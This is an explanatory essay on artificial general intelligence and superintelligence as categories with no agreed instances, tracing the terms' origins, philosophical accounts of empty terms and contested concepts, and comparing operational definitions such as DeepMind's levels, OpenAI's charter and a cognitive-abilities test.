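# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as categories of AI without agreed instances

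## Where do the categories of general AI and superintelligence come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are proposed categories of artificial intelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which people, which tasks and how to measure the match. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. Reference works usually contrast both with narrow AI, which performs one task or a limited set of tasks, and say that only narrow AI exists. But the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig have argued that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already count as AGI, according to IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024).

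### Two ways of sorting AI

Teaching pages give two lists of "types of AI", often side by side. The first sorts systems by capability. IBM's guide to the types of AI lists narrow AI, general AI and super AI. It classes Siri, Alexa, IBM's own Watson and ChatGPT as narrow, and calls every other form theoretical. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, adapted IBM's list into a table in *What is AI?*, which calls narrow AI "the only type of AI that exists today" and puts "N/A" in place of examples for general and super AI. EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, says more cautiously that most researchers agree no computer system has reached human-like intelligence.

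The second list sorts systems by how they work, specifically by what they can remember and represent. Arend Hintze, an AI researcher at Michigan State University, set it out in *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016), an essay for The Conversation that Robohub republished. He was responding to a White House report that forecast no machine with broad, human-level intelligence in the next twenty years. Hintze thought the report focused too much on machine learning and deep learning, and he wanted to identify what those methods lacked.

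- Reactive machines (Type I) respond only to the present situation. Hintze's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It looked at the board as it stood and, apart from a rarely used rule about repeated moves, ignored everything that had happened before.
- Limited-memory machines (Type II) follow things over time. A self-driving car tracks the speed and direction of the cars around it, but it does not store those observations as experience to learn from, the way a human driver does.
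- Machines with a theory of mind (Type III) would represent other people and creatures as having thoughts and emotions that affect their behaviour.
- Self-aware machines (Type IV) would also represent themselves. Hintze equated this with consciousness.

Hintze gave examples of the first two types and none of the others. He considered drawing the line between present and future machines after Type II, and he thought self-aware machines were "probably far" off. Coursera, the online course provider, dropped these qualifications and stated that the first two types exist and the last two are conceptual.

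The two lists classify AI by different criteria, although some pages fit one inside the other. TechTarget's *The different types of AI explained* places Hintze's first two types within narrow AI. That works for Deep Blue and a self-driving car, but Hintze's types set no standard of performance. Deep Blue belongs to the lowest type, yet it played chess better than the world champion. Built In's *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence* combines the three categories and the four types into one list, and describes the classifications as "more of a storyline than a taxonomy". That description fits both lists, and the history of the terms explains much of the reason.

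### Origins of the terms

The idea of superintelligence is older than the idea of AGI. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, called it an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

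Despite that proviso, Good was mainly urging people to build an ultraintelligent machine. He opens by saying that human survival depends on building one early. Much of the paper is about how to do it, with sections on how a machine might represent meaning and retrieve information. He thought it more likely than not that someone would succeed within the twentieth century.

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong" and "weak" AI for an unrelated dispute, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. The terms name these two views rather than levels of machine capability.

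Searle wanted to refute strong AI. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols. If the rules were good enough, his answers would look exactly like those of a native speaker, but he would still understand no Chinese. Since he would be doing everything the computer does, he concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. A more capable machine would not settle the argument,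 because Searle already assumed that the machine performs perfectly.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects molecule by molecule. By advanced AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take over from a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.

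That condition follows from Gubrud's subject, the stability of arms races. He argued that people limit how fast a state can arm because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit and leave a war machine that could run itself, and rivals who expected this would feel pressure to start building first. Gubrud also doubted that such machines would stay at human level for long. Each copy would be ready without a twenty-year education and would have direct access to fast processors and databases, so reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability.

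The people who made the phrase popular did not know about Gubrud. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond", and they needed a title. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), recalls that the working title was "Real AI" and that he thought it too controversial. As he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt that it lacked pizazz but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years afterwards. (Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while Bergmann and Downie give 2007.)

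The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel objected that the opposite of strong is weak, which seemed an insulting word for a chess player like Deep Blue, and that "strong AI" already had Searle's meaning in philosophy. He liked that "AGI" echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he admitted that "general" was a problem because no real system will ever be good at everything.

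Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave Good's idea the name now in use. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among which he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would be conscious. Bostrom added postscripts to the paper until 2008, but a *FAQ* he posted in August 1998 already leaves both questions open. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

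Bostrom needed the definition for a forecast. He estimated the human brain's speed at roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec, working from the retina, estimated 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 reached 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024. With some further assumptions about software, Bostrom made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The definition gave the forecast an endpoint, but it includes no way to measure general wisdom or to tell when a machine has reached that endpoint. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording to any intellect whose cognitive performance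 "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This version drops the comparison with the best human brains, so on a literal reading it sets a lower bar.

### From research goal to type

Goertzel and Pennachin's title named what their contributors were trying to build. Nobody was using it to classify existing machines, so the lack of any that fitted would not have seemed odd. Goertzel recalls that Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", and Goertzel kept "narrow AI" as the contrast to AGI. Because narrow AI covers actual systems, pairing it with AGI makes AGI look like a second class of systems rather than a goal. Bostrom's "superintelligence" could then be added as a third. It is unclear who first listed the three together.

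Current explainers still describe AGI both as a kind of AI and as a goal. Bergmann and Downie introduce it as "a hypothetical stage in the development of machine learning" and in the next sentence call it the "fundamental, abstract goal of AI development". Syracuse University presents narrow, general and superintelligent AI as a progression. UNLV's table goes furthest in treating general AI as a kind, because every row has the same columns, including one for examples, where the entry for general AI is "N/A". A reader who sees general AI one row below Siri will naturally take them for two kinds of machine, one of which is missing. If AGI is a goal, though, "N/A" only means that researchers had not reached it when the table was made.

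### Breadth, level and consciousness

The list of three also combines properties that were separate in the original definitions. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, and level is how well it does them compared with people. Whether the system has a mind, in the sense of understanding or experiencing anything, is a separate question. The definitions differ in what they require for each property.

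| Term | Breadth | Level | Mind or consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | All intellectual activities | Far above any person | No condition in the definition |
| Strong AI (Searle) | No condition | No condition | Required |
| AGI (Gubrud) | Nearly all industrial and military work that needs human intelligence | Equal to the human brain or above it | Not required |
| AGI (Goertzel) | Broad | Human level and beyond | No condition stated |
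| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | Practically every field | Much above the best human brains | Left open |

The step from narrow to general AI is mainly a change in breadth, while the step from general AI to superintelligence is a change in level. Placing all three on a single scale hides this difference and leaves no good place for a system that is high on one measure and low on the other. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person but does nothing else. Bergmann and Downie accept that Deep Blue and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, arguably reached "a narrow version of superhuman intelligence". Goertzel had also noticed the problem, and in a conference paper he formally defined the generality of an intelligence separately from its degree.

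Early chatbots had the opposite profile, broad but less skilled. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". According to METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they rated ChatGPT and Gemini "Emerging", with abilities in a broad range of domains but below the median skilled person in most of them. IBM classed ChatGPT as narrow AI, arguing that it is limited to the single task of text-based chat. This is a weak reason, because text chat can involve translation, tax questions and computer programming, and almost any worker would look narrow if typing counted as one task. Bergmann and Downie argue for the same conclusion more convincingly, on the ground that a language model cannot go and learn something outside its training, such as driving a car.

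Popular pages are most muddled about consciousness. TechTarget's *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?* gives "strong AI" as another name for both AGI and superintelligence, and lists self-awareness and consciousness among the abilities AGI would have. IBM's guide to the types of AI also equates AGI with strong AI. Bergmann and Downie, also writing for IBM, distinguish the two, and suggest that people confuse them because they usually take consciousness to be either a prerequisite or a consequence of general intelligence. It may be either, but neither Gubrud nor Bostrom made it part of his definition. If it is part of the definition, as on TechTarget's list, a machine that could do every job a person can do would not qualify as AGI until someone had also shown that it was conscious.

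## What does it mean for a category of AI to have no instances?

Saying that AGI does not exist means that nothing yet belongs to the category, but it doesn't settle what the term means. In philosophy, a term's intension is its meaning, and its extension is the set of things it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* explains the difference with "the morning star" and "the evening star". Both phrases refer to the planet Venus, but a person can understand both without knowing this, because people learned it from astronomy, not from studying the words.

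A phrase can also have a meaning but refer to nothing. The logician Gottlob Frege gave the example of "the least rapidly convergent series". A convergent series is an infinite sum that approaches a fixed total, and for any such series a mathematician can construct another that approaches its total more slowly. The phrase is clear enough for someone to prove that no series fits it.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the idea more precise. A term's extension is the set of things it applies to, and he in effect treated its intension as a rule that gives its extension in every possible state of the world. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings in the actual state, but they differ in intension because in some other possible state there are featherless bipeds that are not human. A term is empty when its extension in the actual state has no members, though it may have members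 in other states.

In ordinary logic, "every F is G" counts as true whenever there are no Fs, so in 1940 it was trivially true that every supersonic aircraft was made of glass. Engineers needed a stronger kind of truth, such as that an aircraft flying faster than sound would leave its own noise behind. That was true before anyone had built one, because it concerns states of the world in which such aircraft exist. Ionel Nariţa makes the general point in *Intensional and extensional truth* that when a proposition refers to nothing, its intensional reading determines whether it is true. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion is a conditional of this type. The lack of such a machine does not make the claim false or meaningless, nor does it make the claim true in any useful sense.

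### Four reasons for a lack of instances

Sometimes a category has a clear condition for membership, but nothing has met it. Before October 1947, no aircraft was known to have flown faster than sound in level flight. Engineers knew exactly what would count, and they knew it was physically possible because bullets flew faster than sound. That October, instruments on the Bell X-1 measured a speed of 1.06 times the speed of sound, which was enough to establish that the category had an instance.

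In other cases nothing could meet the condition. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number. Multiplying the primes on any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that the list lacks. I(w), the set of things that meet the condition in state w, is therefore empty in every state, and searching for a member is pointless. The same is true of "round square", so on Carnap's account the two phrases have the same intension. They differ in meaning, so his rule does not capture every difference in meaning. AGI would also belong in this group if the arguments that it is impossible are correct.

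A word may also be too vague to settle whether it applies. One grain of sand is not a heap and ten thousand grains can be, but no single added grain seems to make the difference. Some piles in between are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not heaps. The category still has instances, because large heaps are easy to find, and vagueness prevents agreement only about borderline cases. If AGI is vague in this way, people will disagree about the first systems that come near it but agree about much stronger ones. A dispute over which abilities matter, however, may continue even as machines improve.

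Finally, people may change the condition whenever something comes close to meeting it. Anthropologists used to define humans as the toolmaking animal. In 1960 Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees in Tanzania strip leaves from twigs and use them to fish for termites. Louis Leakey replied that scientists must now redefine "tool", redefine "man" or accept chimpanzees as human. People can keep the category of "other animals with the ability that sets humans apart" empty forever if they choose a different ability each time another animal shows the current one.

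People who follow AI use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. In his September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after each advance, including the programs that won at chess and Go. He thinks the leading AI companies are now trying to erase that boundary.

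It is sometimes reasonable to drop a test after a machine passes it. Chess once looked like a good sign of general intelligence because people who excelled at it could also do many other things. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else, so chess turned out to be poor evidence. Dropping chess as a test did not change Good's much broader condition. The accusation of cheating is fair only when someone changes the condition itself after seeing a result. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint on how to judge definitions of AGI, Aguilera Briones (2026) proposes the sensible rule that a revised threshold should apply only to future results, whether it has been raised or lowered.

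### Eka-aluminium and Vulcan

Some scientific terms for things nobody had yet seen were more clearly defined than "artificial general intelligence". In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted that an element he called eka-aluminium would fill a gap below aluminium in his periodic table. He gave it an atomic weight of about 68, a density of 5.9 or 6.0 times that of water, a low melting point and an oxide with two atoms of metal for every three of oxygen. In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found unfamiliar lines in the spectrum of a zinc ore and named the new element gallium. Its atomic weight is 69.7, and it melts in a warm hand. Lecoq first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one had a density of 5.9.

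In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had calculated an unknown planet should be, based on irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and proposed that an unseen planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was pulling on it from inside its orbit. The proposed planet became known as Vulcan. (Harold Noonan (2021), in *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong*, credits Jacques Babinet with suggesting one earlier, in 1846.) Astronomers looked for Vulcan during eclipses and on days when it should have crossed the face of the Sun. A few people claimed to have seen it, but none of the sightings was confirmed. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

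Mendeleev's prediction was easy to check because he had published several values before there was any candidate. Lecoq could weigh and melt gallium, and when one figure disagreed with the prediction, a better measurement resolved the discrepancy. Astronomers could also test the Vulcan hypothesis, and they eventually concluded that the planet didn't exist, but the hypothesis was harder to rule out. Only one anomaly supported it, and after each failed search someone could propose that the planet was smaller or was actually several bodies.

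Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence usually give a date but few measurable properties like the density Mendeleev predicted for gallium. Bostrom's 1998 forecast is only partly testable, because later machines could confirm or refute his figures for computer speed but not show whether anyone had reached superintelligence. Even a precisely defined AGI would differ from gallium, which already existed and could not be adjusted to fit Mendeleev's predictions. A developer, however, can train a system on the tasks in a published test, and the system may then match the description without having the broader ability the test was meant to detect.

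### Descriptions and samples

Mendeleev could name an element before anyone had found it because he had a precise description. Saul Kripke argued in a 1973 talk, *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, that many words for natural things work differently. Because there are tigers around, people can use "tiger" for those animals and whatever shares their inner nature, and leave biologists to discover what that nature is. A yellow animal with black stripes that turned out to be a reptile inside would not be a tiger, just as fool's gold is not gold.

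There is no such sample for unicorns. The myth describes an animal that looks like a horse with one horn, but leaves out its anatomy. Two very different species could fit the description equally well, and nothing would determine which were the unicorns. Kripke concluded that nobody can properly say there might have been unicorns. Finding one-horned horses would not be enough to show that unicorns existed, because the myth would also have to be about those animals, through some historical connection with them. He allowed that if a story gave a complete biological specification, an animal that matched it by accident might count.

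Many people find it hard to believe Kripke's claim that there could not have been unicorns. *Comments on Naming and Necessity* quotes his remark that the example "doesn't ever convince anyone", and suggests that he may mean something different by "unicorn" from everybody else. Michael Dummett thought there could have been unicorns, though *Could there have been unicorns?* defends Kripke against him. Noonan argues that the conclusion does not depend on Kripke's general theory of names. A storyteller only pretends to name a species, so even a philosopher who thinks real names abbreviate descriptions can agree that "unicorn" names nothing. Vulcan is a different case, because astronomers really meant to name a planet and failed.

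Gubrud and Goertzel used "AGI" to describe something that engineers might build, not as a pretence or a mistaken sighting, so Kripke's argument about fiction does not directly apply. His contrast between descriptions and samples is still relevant. If a description fixes what "AGI" applies to, any machine that meets the description is AGI, whatever goes on inside it.

Some people instead define general intelligence from an existing example. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) starts from animals with brains, which it calls "the only general intelligence that already exists", and concludes that a generally intelligent agent in a changing environment must keep learning throughout its life. Taken strictly, this would mean that a machine that stopped learning when its training ended is not AGI, even if it could do every job in an office. Two people could then agree about everything a machine does and still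 disagree about whether it is AGI.

### A kind of thing or a line on a scale?

A sample helps only if its members share something worth discovering. Water and gold are natural kinds, meaning that each has an underlying nature that explains how it behaves. For human intelligence, the obvious candidate for such a nature is the g factor. People who do well on one sort of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a hidden general factor. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) summarises the objections. The statistical method behind g can show that a single common cause would explain the pattern, but it cannot rule out other causes. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating g as shorthand for the correlations, but then it gives no reason to think intelligence has an inner nature that a machine could share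 or lack.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats general intelligence as an evaluation of how a system behaves in its context, and rejects the search for an inner nature.

Clocks are defined by their function, so a sundial and a wristwatch are both clocks even though they have no parts in common. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (2023) argues for defining intelligence the same way, purely by a system's inputs and outputs. Adapting a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, it says that a zoologist's definition of swimming is not much use for studying how submarines move.

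It is difficult to decide how finely to describe the function that defines a kind of AI. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that the word "predictors" would group a medical risk score with a matchmaking algorithm and military targeting software. Adding detail produces a series of kinds, each inside the one before it, and one can study any of them. AGI divides in the same way. Systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks form a large kind. Those that perform them as well as the median adult form a smaller one, and those that match the best expert at every task form a smaller one still. A system can belong to the largest kind but not the smallest, so someone has to decide which kind to call AGI.

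A particular level of skill can matter because of what happens when machines reach it, even though skill is a scale and Musser quotes Goertzel as calling the human level "an arbitrary point". Speed also increases smoothly, yet air flows differently around an aircraft once it passes the speed of sound. Good and Gubrud each gave a reason to expect something similar of machines. For Good, the important point was when machines could design better machines than people can, and for Gubrud it was when they could replace people throughout industry and war. A machine might reach one of these points long before the other. Most of the definitions so far describe a functional kind with a minimum level of skill, and where to set that level depends on which consequence one has in mind.

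### Contested or merely confused?

This choice also depends on values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Calling a machine generally intelligent partly means that it has the abilities that matter. W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some evaluative words, such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice", give rise to endless but genuine disputes.

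Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no points or official judges, and the champions are the team that plays best. One team relies on the speed of its bowling and another on direction, while others might favour height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions and try to get others to accept their standard of good play as well. Even if everyone admits that one team has the most supporters, the other teams' supporters do not concede that it plays best.

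W. B. Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must credit a valued achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank the parts differently. What counts as success must be open to unpredictable change. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the word, and have some appreciation of their criteria. AGI fits these first five conditions fairly well, although people who fear it use the word for a danger more than an achievement. Aguilera Briones also finds a partial fit.

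Gallie added the last two conditions to exclude words that are merely confused, as when the teams turn out to be playing different games. First, all sides must accept the authority of an original exemplar, such as an admired early team that they all try to live up to. Second, it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has an exemplar. The human mind is the natural choice, since nearly everyone accepts that people have general intelligence, but there is no agreement on whether a machine should copy how the mind works or only what it can do. Superintelligence has no comparable example. The scientific community might come closest, but Bostrom explicitly excluded it. Competing tests of AGI may improve research by exposing different weaknesses. However, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of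 AI research* (2025) argues that framing a study around a vague and contested concept makes it harder to identify the study's claims.

Aguilera Briones's comparison of three prominent definitions of AGI suggests that the dispute is more a confusion of different concepts than a contest over one. The first definition measures performance across tasks, the second a profile of mental abilities, and the third how efficiently a system learns new skills. He concludes that these are "three quantities" and not three estimates of one. Even if he is right, I doubt that giving each quantity its own name would end the argument, because the name "AGI" is valuable. He notes that whoever fixes the definition can affect company valuations and the timing of regulation, so people would probably keep arguing about which of the three deserved to be called AGI.

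### Replacing the concept

Carnap took a more practical approach, which he called explication. He replaced an unclear concept with a more exact one that does the job better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar to the old one in its intended uses, fruitful for theory, and otherwise as simple as possible. The new concept can be less similar to the old one if that serves the other aims. For example, everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. No replacement is the only correct one, and an old concept can have several for different purposes.

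Arguments about AGI can confuse the claim that a system is AGI with the claim that it is a big step towards AGI. Carnap found a similar confusion in discussions of confirmation. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that plausible assumptions about when evidence E confirms a hypothesis H lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap separated two senses of "confirms". In the absolute sense, E confirms H if the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is above a chosen threshold. In the incremental sense, E confirms H if it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). The absurd result came from mixing assumptions that fit the absolute sense with assumptions that fit the incremental one.

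Anyone can make a definition of AGI exact by choosing a list of tasks and a pass mark. Requiring similarity to the existing concept rules out some definitions, such as one that a pocket calculator meets. It is harder to show that a definition is fruitful. The new concept of fish helped biologists make true generalizations about fish, but it is unclear what generalizations would hold for every system above some AGI threshold and not for those below it.

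The choice of definition also depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones wants a definition that lets independent judges give a public verdict, and he accepts that other purposes would need other definitions. A forecaster needs one tied to measurable trends, while a regulator who wants an early warning should tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a final verdict. Georg Brun (2016) would not count all of this as explication, because he limits the term to re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes. On his view, making "AGI" exact enough to decide a contract may be worthwhile, but it differs from improving a scientific concept.

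The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication only changes the subject, leaving the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that nothing is lost if they disappear when someone states them clearly. His reply works for AGI when the original question was muddled. It works less well for someone who wants to know whether a machine will be able to do her job, because a precise test of something else doesn't answer her question.

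## How do the main definitions decide whether a system is AGI?

An operational definition gives a test or measurement for deciding whether something belongs to a category. For AGI, it has to specify what to measure, which people to compare the system with, and what result counts as a pass. Most current definitions are based on one of four things: performance across many tasks, economic value, a profile of mental abilities, or how efficiently a system learns. An older mathematical definition of intelligence covers people, animals and machines but has no pass mark. Few of these definitions specify all three requirements, and many disagreements about whether a particular system is AGI come from what the definitions leave out.

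### Performance across tasks

Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of AGI in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually called *Levels of AGI*. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and settled on one based only on what a system can do, so it does not require consciousness or human-like understanding. It does not require physical skills either, though they would make a system more general. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it.

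The scheme combines level and breadth, under the names "performance" and "generality".

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
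| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues think Level 2, "Competent AGI", comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the same standard, which it describes as median human level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the best chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple programming, but as Emerging overall because they did worse on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

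Above Level 1, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard harder to meet than "median human" suggests. Most adults cannot program at all, so a system that matches the median programmer is far better at programming than the median adult. If the list of tasks included programming, tax law and Japanese, hardly any individual would be Competent at most of them.

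The share of tasks a system must pass is less clear. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, which could mean just over half of them. But Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100% because people have gaps in their abilities too, and they decline to set a figure. They add that testers can show a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A system that failed one task in ten could therefore qualify if "most" means just over half, but be ruled out if people can typically do the tasks it failed.

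The list of tasks is also unfinished. Morris and colleagues want it to include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but they leave open whether any task should be required. They don't propose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), but they think one should let testers keep adding new tasks, because nobody could list everything a general intelligence might do.

Another objection is that the DeepMind scheme has five grades of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality by how many kinds of task a system can handle, and one of their higher levels requires mastery of the majority of human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, presents this as a correction to the DeepMind levels. Their grading would help to describe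 a system that is excellent at a third of all office work, which is too broad to be narrow in the ordinary sense but not broad enough to be general.

### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It specifies neither a test nor who decides whether a system has passed, which became a practical problem when a contract relied on the term. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

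"Most" is ambiguous here as well. A system might outperform people only in the best-paid 40% of jobs, which could account for more than half of all wages but less than half of all working hours. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. The charter's literal wording includes it, because people pay for plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. METR's working definition avoids this question by requiring AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

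"Outperform humans" in OpenAI's charter could mean beating the average worker, the best worker or whoever currently does the job. Morris and colleagues place the charter's standard at their Level 4, the 99th percentile, which is two levels above the one they think matches most ideas of AGI. On that reading, a system could fit most ideas of AGI long before it met OpenAI's definition.

The words "highly autonomous" add a condition that most other definitions lack. A system that does excellent work only when a person guides each step would not qualify. The DeepMind scheme rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone, because people may choose to limit what a capable system does by itself.

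Other economic definitions are easier to check but have less to do with intelligence. METR lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. He called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" rather than AGI. An accountant could check the result, but a system might pass by luck, fraud or skill at one kind of trading.

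The case for economic definitions is that many people care about AGI mainly because of what it would do to their jobs. But sales and employment depend on much more than ability. A capable system might earn nothing because the law prohibits its use, and a less capable one might replace workers because it is cheap. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Aguilera Briones cites a forecasting standard that partly avoids the problem. It requires that AI could feasibly automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers use it. However, feasibility is hard to judge without putting the system to work.

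### A profile of mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The group of more than thirty included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who have often disagreed about AI. They based their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and narrower ones within them, such as induction.

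The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. A system is AGI if it scores 100%. The group published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
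| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
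| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing new memories, even though the tasks for that ability are easy for people, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the name of someone they met yesterday. Neither model earned any of the four retrieval points for not inventing facts. Both scored low on speed because they earned nothing for tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer, though they read, wrote and calculated quickly.

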